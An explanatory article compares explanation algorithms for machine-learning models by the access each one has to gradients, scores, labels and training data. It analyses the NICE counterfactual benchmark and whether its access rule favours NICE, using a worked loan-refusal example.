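# Fair comparison of explanation algorithms: equal access to training data and model outputs

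## What an explanation algorithm can see of a model and its data

An explanation algorithm takes a trained machine-learning model and returns an account of why the model gave a particular output. These algorithms are needed because many models in everyday use, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, are too complicated for people to work out the reason for a decision by reading the parameters. An algorithm's access is everything it may use to produce an explanation. Some algorithms use the model's internal weights, some only send the model inputs and collect its outputs, and some also use the training data. When two algorithms have different access, a benchmark that compares their speed and the quality of their explanations may partly measure the difference in access.

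The usual example in this literature is a refused loan. Suppose a bank scores applicants on income and savings, both in units of 10,000, with the formula

score = sigmoid(0.5 × income + 0.2 × savings − 2)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. The bank approves applicants who score at least 0.5. An applicant with income 2 and savings 1 has a sum of −0.8 and a score of 0.31, so the bank rejects the application.

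A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that gets a different decision. For example, this applicant would have had the loan with an income of 36,000 instead of 20,000. *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them* (Guidotti, 2022) adds that the difference between the two inputs should be minimal, but leaves open what "minimal" means because that depends on the application. A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. Many attribution methods also aim for completeness, which *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) defines as the requirement that the attributions, plus a constant for the case in which every feature is absent, add up to the model's output. For the refused applicant, one such attribution of the sum inside the sigmoid gives 1.0 to income and 0.2 to savings, with a constant of −2.

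### Why benchmarks measure both speed and quality

A refused applicant has many possible counterfactuals, which researchers rank by properties such as sparsity (how few features change), proximity (how far the input moves) and plausibility (how closely the result resembles real data). These properties can conflict even in the two-feature loan model. Raising income alone to 3.6 changes one feature and moves the applicant 1.6 units. Raising income to 3.38 and savings to 1.55 also reaches the boundary and moves the applicant only 1.49 units in a straight line, but it changes both features. If the benchmark instead adds up the changes to each feature, the income-only counterfactual is closer (1.6 against 1.93). A third counterfactual leaves income at 2 and raises savings to 5, which is sparse but perhaps not very plausible if few people with that income have saved that much.

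Proximity also affects which features seem to have caused the decision. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes two approved alternatives that differ only in the applicant's gender. If the model ignores gender and the applicant receives the more distant alternative, gender will look like a cause of the refusal even though it had no effect.

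Two further measures are validity, the share of returned counterfactuals that get the desired decision, and coverage, the share of inputs for which a method finds a valid counterfactual. A method that returns counterfactuals for 50 of 100 refused applicants, all of them valid, has 100% validity and 50% coverage. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) defines coverage a little more strictly, counting only people for whom a solution exists and requiring the counterfactual to be plausible. All these measures are proxies, and none of the papers collected for the review *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) included a user study.

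Some uses of explanations require speed. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022), in *NICE*, describe Belgian customs, which handles around 9.5 declarations a second and whose officers check many high-risk cases each minute. An explanation that arrives after the officer has moved on is of little use. They also note that US law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, so lenders need a method that can explain every refusal, and that a customer at the counter will not wait an hour. In a recent benchmark of counterfactual methods, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, found that average running times ranged from 11.70 to 474.4 seconds across the single-case explainers in their main comparison.

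Quality and running time are hard to interpret separately, because a search can usually improve quality by running longer and trying more candidates, or finish sooner by stopping early. Feature attributions have different measures of quality but the same trade-off. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) separates methods that need a small number of backward passes through the model from methods that query the model on many altered inputs. Only someone with access to the model's internals can run a backward pass.

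### Levels of model access

Four levels of model access are enough for most purposes. For the refused applicant they look like this:

| Level | What the algorithm receives |
|---|---|
| Label only | "refused" |
| Output score | 0.31 |
| Gradient | a slope of 0.107 for income and 0.043 for savings |
| Full internals | the formula, with its weights 0.5, 0.2 and −2 |

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes with each input feature, computed from the model's internals. Karimi and colleagues use essentially these four levels, but call the label-only level "query access" and the score level "class probabilities".

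Verma and colleagues distinguish three levels of model access: complete internals, gradients, and the prediction function alone, which they call black-box. Of the 29 algorithms in their summary table, ten need only the prediction function, nine need gradients, eight need complete internals, and two can use either gradients or the prediction function alone. (The review later appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* as Verma, Boonsanong and colleagues (2024), *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning*.) The black-box level merges labels and scores, since a prediction function may return either. This is reasonable for sorting a literature, but in a benchmark it hides a difference that can be large, because a score shows whether a small change to the input helped and a label usually does not.

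Explanation techniques for language models need different levels of access to the model. *PromptExp* (2024), which explains how parts of a prompt affect a model's answer, offers one technique that needs the whole network to compute gradients, one that needs logits (the raw scores behind each candidate word), and two that need only the words the model produces. It recommends the last two when a provider withholds some or all logits. *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (2024) warns that black-box access to a commercial model may not include probabilities.

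A gradient reveals more about a model than a label does, whether the goal is to copy the model or to explain it, because a label for a digit image is one of ten possibilities, while a gradient contains a number for every pixel. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, summarises research that measured the difference for copying. To copy a small network that classifies handwritten digits, at 95% accuracy, an attacker needed 10 gradient queries or 1,000 label queries. For two larger image networks, and a lower accuracy target, gradients cut the number of queries roughly tenfold. Copying a model is a different task from explaining it, so these ratios do not carry over directly to explanation algorithms.

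Feature attribution methods can be divided into those that use gradients and those that don't. *OpenXAI* (2022), a benchmark for attributions, includes six methods. Four of them (Vanilla Gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Gradient × Input) need access to the model's internals. The other two, LIME and SHAP, work from inputs and outputs, but they require a fitting step that the gradient methods don't. LIME fits a simple linear model around the input, and SHAP estimates Shapley values, which divide a total among contributors using a rule from game theory.

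The vocabulary for access is not uniform. "Model-agnostic" normally means that a method uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so it can explain any model. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) places a hybrid or gray-box category between model-agnostic and model-specific methods, for methods that read some of a model's intermediate outputs but don't need its full architecture. "White-box" usually refers to the model alone, but *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* extends it to the training data and training procedure. A paper that reports "white-box access" could therefore leave readers unsure whether the algorithm had access to the training data.

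### Levels of data access

Explanation algorithms also differ in their access to data, which benchmark reports tend to describe less carefully than access to the model. Some methods use no data. Growing Spheres, a counterfactual method, searches for the smallest change to the input that flips the decision, without relying on existing records. Other methods use summary statistics. SEDC, another counterfactual method, replaces a feature's value with the feature's mean, or with its most common value if the feature is categorical, and checks whether the decision flips.

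Distance measures often need summary statistics too. The R package *counterfactuals* (Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues, 2025) measures proximity with the Gower distance, which divides each numerical change by the feature's range in the observed data. Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who framed counterfactual search as an optimisation problem in 2017, instead divide by the feature's typical deviation from its median. A method that minimises either distance uses the data a little, even if it is described as needing only the model.

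An algorithm with more access may have a sample of records or the full training set. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (2020) stresses that the sample should follow the same distribution as the training data, or the explanations may not fit how the model behaves on the cases it was built for. It notes that using the training set itself is standard practice. Having records can make the search very simple. WhatIf, one of the methods in the R package, returns the most similar past case that the model classified differently. It needs features and predicted labels. NICE, the method of Brughmans and colleagues, also starts from a past case but accepts only cases that the model classified correctly, so it needs the true outcomes as well.

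Training data may be harder to get than the model. According to *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, commercial vendors of language models generally do not release their training data and often do not publish even a coarse summary of it.

### Model calls, prior training and the scoring metric

Three other resources are easy to overlook. One is the number of model calls, meaning evaluations of the explained model on one input. Model calls and running time are related but not interchangeable. Ten thousand calls to a small model on the researcher's own machine may take a second, while the same number of calls to a bank's online service may be slow or costly, or the bank may refuse them. Karimi and colleagues doubt that an organisation would give an outside party even an interface without a rate limit.

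Algorithms also differ in prior training time, which a benchmark misses if it times only the explanations. Most counterfactual methods solve a new search problem for every input, whereas an amortised method trains a generator once and uses it for every explanation. Only one of the 29 algorithms in the table by Verma and colleagues was amortised, and they describe it as very fast once trained. Whether it is faster overall depends on how many explanations the user wants. If training takes an hour, and each explanation then takes a hundredth of a second where a competitor needs ten seconds, the amortised method takes less total time after roughly 360 explanations.

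A method may also have information about the scoring metric built into it. Plausibility cannot be measured directly, so each benchmark chooses a proxy, and a method may happen to optimise the same one. Furman and colleagues score plausibility with a normalizing flow, a neural network that estimates how common a given data point is. One of the methods they compare, PPCEF, takes a trained flow as an input to its own search. MOC, one of the methods that Dandl and colleagues implement, simultaneously minimises explicit formulas for validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility, so it would have an advantage in any benchmark that scored with those formulas. This is legitimate, and a user who cares about exactly that property should want a method that optimises it. But a high score is then weaker evidence that the counterfactuals are realistic in a broader sense.

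### One refused loan at each level of access

An algorithm with full access to the loan model's internals doesn't need to search. Holding savings at 1, it solves 0.5 × income + 0.2 − 2 = 0 and gets an income of 3.6. It can also prove that no smaller rise in income would be enough. For much larger models, solvers do the same job, and Karimi and colleagues report that such methods typically guarantee both an optimal answer and perfect coverage.

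With gradient access, one gradient at the applicant's position gives slopes of 0.107 for income and 0.043 for savings. Both are positive, so both should rise, and a unit of income raises the score about two and a half times as much as a unit of savings. To work out how far to move, the algorithm also needs the score. If it knows that the output passes through a sigmoid, it can divide the slopes by 0.31 × 0.69 to recover the weights, 0.5 and 0.2, and calculate the required income of 3.6 directly. Otherwise, it can treat the slope as constant and divide the missing 0.19 by 0.107, which suggests an income of about 3.78. The score there is 0.52, so the point is a valid counterfactual but slightly farther from the applicant than necessary. A second gradient at that point brings the answer back almost exactly to 3.6.

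With output scores only, the algorithm has to estimate the slopes by raising and lowering each feature slightly. Raising income to 2.1 gives a score of 0.3208, and lowering it to 1.9 gives 0.2994. The difference, divided by 0.2, is the same slope of 0.107. Estimating the slope for savings takes two more calls. The total is four calls in place of one gradient, and each additional feature adds two more. The search then continues as before.

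If the algorithm sees only labels, all four nudges return "refused", so it can't tell which direction to move in. It has to guess a distant point and work inwards. Suppose it tries an income of 6 and the bank approves. Halving the interval each time, it then tries 4 (approved), 3 (refused), 3.5 (refused), 3.75 (approved) and 3.625 (approved). After six calls it knows that the boundary lies between 3.5 and 3.625. It has learned nothing about savings, where a separate search would have ended at 5, and it could not have known beforehand that income was the shorter route. With twenty features and their combinations, the number of directions to try becomes a serious problem.

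Training data may make the search unnecessary. If the records contain an approved applicant with income 4 and savings 1, the algorithm can return that person's figures. It needs no gradient or score, and no new calls if the bank has stored its past decisions. The answer is slightly worse on proximity (a rise of 2 instead of 1.6), equally sparse, and plausible in the sense that such a person exists. The record also helps a label-only search, which can start with incomes between 2 and 4 and reach the same precision in four calls instead of six.

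Summary statistics help less reliably. If the average applicant has income 3 and savings 2, substituting both averages gives a sum of −0.1, and the bank still refuses. A method restricted to averages would then return nothing for this applicant and lose coverage for a reason unrelated to the order in which it tried the features.

### Matched access and native access

A benchmark of explanation algorithms can test which search strategy is better given the same information, or which tool serves a given user best. To compare search strategies, the researcher limits every method to the same access, which can be called matched access. If one method then finds closer counterfactuals in fewer calls, it cannot be because it received more information. To find the best tool for a user, the researcher lets each method use the access it was designed for, called native access, as long as the user has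 that access too.

The case for native access is that withholding available information wastes it. *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019) argues that anyone with access to a model's internals should use a method built for that type of model, because finding good counterfactuals for a black box can be very difficult. A bank's own modelling team has the weights, the training data and unlimited calls to the model, but a consumer organisation testing the bank from outside probably does not. The best tool for the bank may be one that the consumer organisation cannot run, so a native-access ranking is informative only for users whose access resembles that of the benchmark.

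Giving methods equal access sometimes means changing them. Dandl and colleagues altered WhatIf to make it easier to compare with MOC. The original works with predicted labels, while their version also accepts predicted probabilities, uses MOC's distance measure by default, and can return several counterfactuals instead of one. These changes are sensible, but they mean that the benchmark tests a slightly different method from the published one. Giving every method the training set equalises access, but it does not help a method that has no use for the data.

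The two questions can also lead to different readings of the same result. Guidotti measured running time as well as quality, and found that explainers which select real records, or build their counterfactuals only from real feature values, typically offered the best trade-offs. Explainers that generate synthetic examples by optimisation were typically not efficient. This is fairly direct advice for a user who holds the records, but it is ambiguous evidence about the search ideas themselves, because the optimisers might have done better if they had also been able to start from a record.

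Researchers who match access must still choose the level of access, and that choice can determine which algorithm wins. For example, a gradient search and a lookup of approved applicants both work on the loan model with native access. The search ends at an income of 3.6, and the lookup returns 4 without calling the model. With scores only, the search still works, using four calls per step, but the lookup cannot run because it has no records. With labels and training records only, the lookup works, but the search cannot take its first step because every small change to the input still returns "refused".

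## The NICE benchmark: every counterfactual method limited to output scores

Brughmans and colleagues introduced the counterfactual method NICE and compared it with six rivals. Every method could use the training data and the model's output scores, but none could use gradients, which two of the rivals normally do. Those two averaged between 19 seconds and 34 minutes per explanation, while no version of NICE averaged more than about two seconds. How much of that gap comes from withholding gradients depends on the model being explained, since the benchmark's neural network has useful gradients and its random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) does not.

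### How NICE finds a counterfactual

NICE, short for Nearest Instance Counterfactual Explanations, starts from a real past case and copies features from it until the decision changes:

1. It searches the training data for the record most similar to the input, among the records that the model puts in the other class and classifies correctly.
2. It lists the features on which the input differs from this record, which is called the nearest unlike neighbour.
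3. For each listed feature, it makes a copy of the input in which that feature takes the neighbour's value, and obtains the model's score for the copy.
4. It keeps the copy with the highest reward, a number calculated from the score. If the decision has flipped, it returns that copy. Otherwise it repeats step 3 with the kept copy and the remaining features.

To measure similarity, NICE adds up range-scaled differences, much like the Gower distance, and counts a categorical mismatch as 1.

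The refused loan applicant has income 2, savings 1 and a score of 0.31. Suppose the nearest approved applicant has income 4 and savings 3. Copying only the income raises the refused applicant's score to 0.55, and copying only the savings raises it to 0.40. NICE keeps the income change and stops, because 0.55 is above the bank's threshold of 0.5. The resulting explanation is that an income of 4 would have been enough for approval.

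Now suppose the neighbour has income 3.4 and savings 3. Copying the income gives 0.48 and copying the savings gives 0.40, so neither change is enough. NICE keeps the new income and also copies the savings. The result is identical to the neighbour, which the model approves with a score of 0.57. NICE has full coverage because, if no partial copy flips the decision, the search ends at a record that the model already puts in the other class. This holds for any model, provided the training data contain at least one correctly classified record of that class.

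The guarantee also assumes that every feature may change. Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) point out in *DASH* that NICE does not enforce actionability constraints, such as a rule that a person's age cannot fall. If the neighbour is younger than the applicant, NICE may well copy the neighbour's age.

Three versions of NICE use different rewards. NICE (spars) picks the copy whose score moves furthest towards the other class, which tends to keep the number of changes low. NICE (prox) divides that movement by the distance added. NICE (plaus) multiplies the movement by the fall in an autoencoder's reconstruction error. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses and rebuilds records, and it usually rebuilds unusual ones badly. A fourth version, NICE (none), skips the copying and returns the neighbour itself.

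All three rewards are greedy: they score one change at a time, so the search can miss the best combination. In the first loan example, suppose incomes in the training data span 10 units and savings span 40. Copying the savings then adds only 0.05 to the distance, against 0.2 for the income, and gains more score per unit of distance. NICE (prox) therefore copies the savings first. The bank still refuses, so NICE copies the income too and ends at a distance of 0.25, although changing the income alone would have been enough, at a distance of 0.2.

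NICE makes a modest number of model calls. With m differing features, it needs at most m + (m − 1) + … + 1 = m(m + 1)/2 scores, which is 105 for the 14 features of Adult, a dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In an example from Brughmans and colleagues, the model places a 52-year-old saleswoman from Adult below that threshold. Her nearest unlike neighbour is 54, works 50 hours a week instead of 60, and has a capital gain of $5,178. NICE (none) returns all three differences, NICE (plaus) returns the capital gain and the age, and the other two versions return only the capital gain.

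### Which rivals took part, and with what access

Brughmans and colleagues considered eight published methods and set three conditions. A method had to be model-agnostic, meaning that it had no access to the model's internals. It also had to handle tables that mix numerical and categorical features, and have code that the researchers could use without further assumptions.

The benchmark excluded Growing Spheres because it handles only numerical features. It also excluded MACE, which searches with a logic solver and always finds a counterfactual, because the solver is slow and MACE's public code encodes categorical features in a way that did not fit the other models in the experiment. Brughmans and colleagues class MACE as model-agnostic, but Pal and colleagues describe it as encoding the model itself as a problem for the solver. That requires full access to the model's internals, so MACE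 arguably failed the access condition too. Excluding it makes NICE's coverage look more impressive, because MACE was the only rival besides WIT that could match it.

Six rivals remained:

- WIT, the method of Google's What-If Tool, returns the nearest differently classified record, as WhatIf does.
- CBR (case-based reasoning) looks for pairs of training records that the model classifies differently and that differ in at most two features. It takes the pair closest to the input and changes only those features.
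- SEDC substitutes averages, one feature at a time.
- GeCo is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and selects candidates, and it favours those with few changes.
- DiCE minimises a loss function, a formula that penalises distance and failure to flip the decision, and can return several different counterfactuals.
- CFproto also minimises a loss function, with a term for distance to the training data that speeds up the search.

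WIT and CBR had no usable Python code, so Brughmans and colleagues wrote their own.

According to Brughmans and colleagues, every method needs the training data and the model's scoring output. DiCE and CFproto can also use gradients, and they acknowledge that both would have run faster with them. But they used the model-agnostic versions "to level the playing field", since all the other methods were model-agnostic. Without gradients, a method that minimises a loss function can estimate them numerically by slightly changing each feature, which Brughmans and colleagues identify as the bottleneck.

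### The experiment

The benchmark uses 40 public datasets, each with two classes and at least 500 records. Brughmans and colleagues trained two models on each dataset, a random forest of 50 to 1,000 trees and a neural network with one hidden layer. They excluded datasets on which neither model reached an AUC of 0.6 (AUC measures how well a model ranks one class above the other, and 0.5 is chance). For each model, they ran ten algorithms, counting the four versions of NICE separately, on 200 test records per dataset. That makes 160,000 attempted explanations, each computed on a single processor of the same type.

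Averages across datasets can mislead, because a distance of 0.3 may be large in one dataset and small in another. Brughmans and colleagues therefore ranked the ten algorithms from 1 (best) to 10 on each input and averaged the ranks. An algorithm that found no counterfactual got the worst rank for that input. A gap of more than 0.151 between two average ranks is statistically significant.

| Method | Coverage, network / forest | Mean time, network | Mean time, forest | Time rank, network / forest |
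|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE (none) | 100% / 100% | 0.004 s | 0.06 s | 1.26 / 1.01 |
| NICE (spars) | 100% / 100% | 0.015 s | 0.57 s | 4.32 / 4.50 |
| NICE (prox) | 100% / 100% | 0.020 s | 0.93 s | 5.31 / 5.79 |
| NICE (plaus) | 100% / 100% | 0.081 s | 2.09 s | 6.60 / 6.80 |
| WIT | 100% / 100% | 0.006 s | 0.10 s | 2.42 / 2.04 |
| CBR | 62.7% / 48.3% | 0.026 s | 0.32 s | 4.49 / 4.09 |
| SEDC | 78.4% / 72.0% | 0.046 s | 1.50 s | 3.65 / 4.50 |
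| GeCo | 49.4% / 39.4% | 1.6 s | 6.5 s | 8.80 / 8.73 |
| CFproto | 76.7% / 68.2% | 19 s | 799 s | 9.88 / 9.71 |
| DiCE | 70.1% / 63.3% | 131 s | 2,017 s | 8.27 / 7.81 |

Most methods are slower on the forest because each of its predictions takes longer. Prediction time affected NICE's speed more than the number of features did. On the dataset with the most features (168), NICE (spars) averaged 0.02 seconds on the network and 0.45 seconds on the forest. NICE (plaus) was the exception, taking 17 seconds on that dataset's forest because it also runs the autoencoder on every copy.

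GeCo's coverage is uncertain because the tables in the May 2022 preprint give 49.4% on the network and 39.4% on the forest, while the text gives 32.4% and 35.5%. GeCo has the lowest coverage either way. The text's sparsity ranks for NICE (spars) also differ slightly from the tables, so the text may describe an earlier run. Brughmans and colleagues later published the study as a journal article, whose abstract reports the same comparison on 40 datasets.

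DiCE has a much higher mean time than CFproto but a better time rank, because a few very slow runs can dominate a mean, whereas each input counts equally in a rank. For example, a method that takes one second on nine inputs and 2,000 seconds on the tenth averages about 201 seconds. A method that always takes 20 seconds has a far lower mean but is slower on nine of the ten inputs. CFproto's rank of 9.88 on the network means that it came last on at least 88% of the inputs, so DiCE must usually have ranked ahead of it but been extremely slow on a minority. DiCE failed to find a counterfactual more often than CFproto, so missing counterfactuals cannot explain its better rank. A user who needs a typical explanation quickly might prefer DiCE, while one who has to explain every case in a large batch would care more about the mean.

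### Quality of the counterfactuals

NICE also did well on quality. The table gives average ranks for the neural network, then for the forest, and lower is better.

| Method | Sparsity | Proximity | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE (none) | 5.17 / 4.73 | 5.10 / 4.56 | 3.10 / 2.91 |
| NICE (spars) | 1.42 / 1.31 | 1.86 / 1.63 | 4.07 / 4.10 |
| NICE (prox) | 1.67 / 1.87 | 1.72 / 1.63 | 4.15 / 4.13 |
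| NICE (plaus) | 3.33 / 3.15 | 3.48 / 3.16 | 3.27 / 2.88 |
| WIT | 5.33 / 4.87 | 5.34 / 4.88 | 3.11 / 2.93 |
| CBR | 4.39 / 5.10 | 5.34 / 5.85 | 6.66 / 6.67 |
| SEDC | 3.16 / 3.34 | 4.10 / 4.24 | 5.31 / 5.16 |
| GeCo | 7.43 / 7.65 | 7.95 / 7.89 | 6.09 / 6.50 |
| CFproto | 5.35 / 5.51 | 4.08 / 4.52 | 5.86 / 5.97 |
| DiCE | 3.67 / 4.11 | 4.85 / 5.50 | 6.61 / 6.43 |

NICE (spars) and NICE (prox) produced the sparsest and closest counterfactuals. NICE (none) and WIT, which return real records, produced the most plausible, though NICE (plaus) matched them on the forest. Brughmans and colleagues concede that their plausibility measure, the autoencoder error, favours NICE (plaus), which optimises it. They therefore added other measures, including the share of counterfactuals that also work on the other model trained on the same data. For the network's counterfactuals, this share was 94.3% for NICE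 (none), 85.6% for WIT, 54.9% for DiCE and 43.5% for CFproto. The order was less favourable to NICE for the forest, where DiCE reached 76.0%, behind NICE (none) at 80.9% but ahead of NICE (plaus) at 69.6% and NICE (spars) at 64.4%.

The quality ranks partly repeat the coverage results, because a missing counterfactual counts as the worst possible one. For example, in the first version of Brughmans and colleagues' paper (April 2021, ten datasets), SEDC found a counterfactual for 69% of inputs on the forest, and more than half of those were the sparsest that any method found. Its sparsity rank was mediocre mainly because it found none for the other 31%. Entering four versions of NICE also widens the gaps between ranks, since a rival that loses to NICE on some input can drop four places instead of one.

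### What the missing gradients cost on each model

A decision tree splits records by thresholds, such as whether income is above 3.2, so a forest's score is constant within each box bounded by the thresholds and jumps at the edges. Inside a box the gradient is zero and doesn't show which changes to a record would move the score. Withholding gradients therefore did not disadvantage DiCE and CFproto on the forest.

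Numerical gradients have the same problem, since a small change to the input usually leaves the forest's score unchanged. In the 2021 version, CFproto's coverage fell from 97% on the network to 73% on the forest, and Brughmans and colleagues suspected that the unchanged scores were the reason. The slow times on the forest are therefore fair evidence against using this kind of search on trees.

Other internals of a forest are very useful, however. In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) read the thresholds from the trees, build a map of all the boxes, and look up the nearest box with the desired class. On forests of 100 trees, their method found the closest possible counterfactual in 1 to 45 milliseconds, after a one-time preparation that took between 0.2 seconds and nine minutes. DiCE, running without gradients, took 0.9 to 2 seconds per input on the same forests. It failed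 on 1% to 17% of inputs, and its counterfactuals were up to 4.8 times as far away as necessary. Khouna and colleagues did not test NICE, but their results show that the rule of Brughmans and colleagues excluded methods that read the trees, which are strong competitors on the forest.

They also cast doubt on DiCE's average of 2,017 seconds in the NICE benchmark, which is at least a thousand times longer. The forests, datasets and computers were different, and the forests of Brughmans and colleagues could be much larger. The search procedure probably differed too, since Khouna and colleagues describe DiCE as a gradient-free method that samples candidates, while Brughmans and colleagues list it under gradient descent. "Model-agnostic DiCE" may refer to more than one algorithm, so 2,017 seconds is better read as the running time of one implementation than as the time needed to work without gradients.

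The restriction disadvantages DiCE and CFproto on the neural network, where they could otherwise use gradients. Comparisons published under other conditions rank the methods differently, but those comparisons differ in more than gradient access. In the NICE benchmark, DiCE was about 80 times slower than GeCo on the network. *GeCo* (2021), the paper that introduced the genetic algorithm, instead reports that DiCE was 15.5 times faster than GeCo on a neural network trained on Adult. In that comparison, DiCE produced each counterfactual in one pass through an autoencoder, so it also benefited from prior training. Its counterfactuals were also less sparse, changing 5.3 features on average.

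NICE's lead on proximity also seems to depend on which methods it is compared with. Pal and colleagues tested their method, DASH, against nine earlier heuristics, including NICE and DiCE, on neural networks for four tabular datasets. DASH, which uses the network's weights and gradients, took a median of 0.06 seconds. In 94.6% of cases, it returned a valid counterfactual within 5% of the shortest distance that any of these methods found. The highest such rate among the nine heuristics was 41.1%, so NICE's was no higher.

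This is not a clean measure of the value of gradients either, because the best of the nine earlier heuristics also used them. The test also counted counterfactuals that broke actionability constraints as failures, which penalises NICE because it does not try to satisfy those constraints. NICE is also limited by copying whole values, which is unrelated to access. For the refused applicant, it returns an income of 4 when 3.6 would be enough. A halving search between the applicant's income and 4 would close most of that gap using labels alone, and DASH includes a similar step.

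A smaller comparison had a similar result. *P²CE* (2026) tests a method described as model-agnostic, although for speed it uses one explainer specific to trees and another specific to neural networks. The method found closer counterfactuals than NICE and DiCE on every dataset and model tested. NICE nearly matched it only on two datasets, with boosted trees, and was faster.

### Equal permission and unequal use

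All ten algorithms in the NICE benchmark could use the training data, but they used it very differently. SEDC takes one typical value per feature, while NICE takes a whole record for which the model's decision differs from the one being explained.

SEDC and NICE (spars) both change one feature at a time and use the same reward, so they differ mainly in where the new values come from. Using a neighbour's values instead of averages raised coverage from 78.4% to 100% on the network and from 72.0% to 100% on the forest, and cut the mean time by about two thirds on both. SEDC's search can end at a record made entirely of averages. The model assigns that record to one class, so SEDC always succeeds when the user wants that class and may fail when the user wants the other one. Users in fraud detection or lending often need explanations for only one decision, so SEDC could have full coverage there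 if the average record falls into the class they want.

WIT and NICE (none) both return a real record, but only NICE filters out the records that the model misclassified. Brughmans and colleagues credit this filter with avoiding regions where the model is uncertain. The filter is a plausible reason why 94.3% of NICE (none)'s counterfactuals for the network also worked on the forest, compared with 85.6% of WIT's, but the two methods also scale distances differently, which could contribute to the gap.

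This does not make the comparison unfair, because making good use of available data is a legitimate advantage of an algorithm, and SEDC could have been designed to use real records too. The benchmark shows that NICE makes excellent use of scores plus a full training set, but it does not test how the methods would compare without the training set.

### Whether the rule favours NICE

One can object that the access rule favors NICE, its authors' own method. NICE never uses gradients, which the rule withholds, and it relies heavily on the training data, which the rule allows in full. DiCE and CFproto lose the gradients that their search was designed to use. A rule that allowed gradients but withheld the training data would be just as equal, and NICE could not run under it.

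Many users are in the situation the rule describes. Brughmans and colleagues argue that tree ensembles, which have no useful gradients, are often the best models for tabular data. Their own results support this, with the forest having the higher AUC on 27 of the 40 datasets, the network on 7, and 6 ties. Users of a closed model offered only as a service can't obtain gradients even if the model is a neural network. An organisation that changes its model every few years also has reason to want an explanation method that will still work with the next one.

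For tree ensembles this is a good reply to the complaint about gradients, although a bank that owns its forest could also use a method that reads the trees. For closed models it is only partly convincing, because a supplier that hides the gradients may well hide the training data too. Brughmans and colleagues acknowledged this in 2021, naming third-party services as a setting where NICE's need for training data is a drawback. The University of Antwerp lists a 2024 paper on a counterfactual algorithm that is both "model-agnostic" and "data-independent", so other researchers apparently treat the two requirements as separate. The rule fits an outside service best when users have suitable records of their own, with known outcomes, and the service returns scores for those records.

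The objection is strongest for a bank that has trained its own neural network and has no reason to give up the gradients. For that bank, the 131 seconds for DiCE and 19 seconds for CFproto are probably overestimates, but the benchmark cannot show by how much, because Brughmans and colleagues ran only one version of each method.

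## The same counterfactual method with and without gradients

To measure how much gradients help, a researcher can run the same method on the same model with and without them. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019) came close to this in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, which introduced CFproto, one of the two methods from which the NICE benchmark withheld gradients. On images of handwritten digits, 100 steps of an ordinary gradient search took 54.64 seconds without access to the model's gradients. The paper's other timings suggest that the same 100 steps take between a quarter and half a second with access. Van Looveren and Klaise also found that training data can replace the gradients with very little computation. Benchmarks that withhold gradients often run a different search instead, under the original method's name.

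### The loss function and its gradient

A gradient-based counterfactual method starts at the input and looks for the set of feature changes that makes a loss function as small as possible. The plain version that Van Looveren and Klaise use as their baseline is

loss = c × L_pred + β × L1 + L2

L1 is the sum of the absolute changes and L2 is the sum of the squared changes, so both penalise distance from the input. L_pred is the prediction term, which penalises failure to flip the decision:

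L_pred = max(p_original − p_other, −κ)

Here p_original is the probability that the model gives to the original class after the changes, and p_other is the highest probability of any other class. The constants c and β are weights, and κ limits how far past the boundary the search can go and still reduce L_pred. Van Looveren and Klaise set κ to 0, so L_pred reaches its minimum as soon as the decision flips.

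For the refused loan applicant, the model gives 0.69 to refusal and 0.31 to approval, so L_pred is 0.38. Raising the applicant's income from 2 to 3 lowers L_pred to 0.15, and L_pred reaches zero at an income of 3.6.

At each step, the search moves the features a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. L1 and L2 depend only on the changes to the features, so anyone can calculate their gradients. L_pred also depends on the model, so its gradient requires the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature. With access to the network, one backward pass provides all these slopes.

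### Two model calls per feature

Without the network, the search can estimate each slope with the central-difference formula:

slope for feature k ≈ [f(x + ε_k) − f(x − ε_k)] / 2ε

Here f is the model's output, and ε_k changes feature k by ε and leaves the other features unchanged. Estimating each slope takes two model calls. The slopes change as the input moves, so the search must re-estimate them all at every step. That takes 60 calls per step for a table with 30 features, and 28 × 28 × 2 = 1,568 calls per step for a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels.

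Running time rises less steeply than the number of model calls because a computer can process many inputs as one batch. Without gradients, the digit search needed 1,568 calls per step but was only roughly 100 to 200 times slower. This estimate is rough because Van Looveren and Klaise timed the search without gradients on only one image per digit. With gradients, a complete search averaged 5,158 steps and 13 seconds. Without them, the same number of steps would take about 47 minutes and about eight million model calls. That many calls would be a serious obstacle if the model were a paid online service.

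### Training data in place of gradients

CFproto adds a term, L_proto, to the loss that pulls the input towards a prototype, a typical or nearby example of another class. For tables, the method uses the model to label a sample of training records and picks a nearby record with a different label. L_proto is proportional to the squared distance from that record. For images, the method compresses the training images with an encoder, the first half of an autoencoder, and uses the average of the five nearest compressed images in the other class as the prototype. The researchers train the encoder themselves, so they can compute its gradients even if the explained model is closed.

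L_proto already moves the search towards another class, so the search can drop L_pred. It then calls the model once per step and needs only the predicted label to check whether the decision has flipped. It returns the point closest to the input among those that flip the decision. The method therefore needs one label per step and a sample of training records, instead of gradients or, on a table of 30 features, 60 scores per step.

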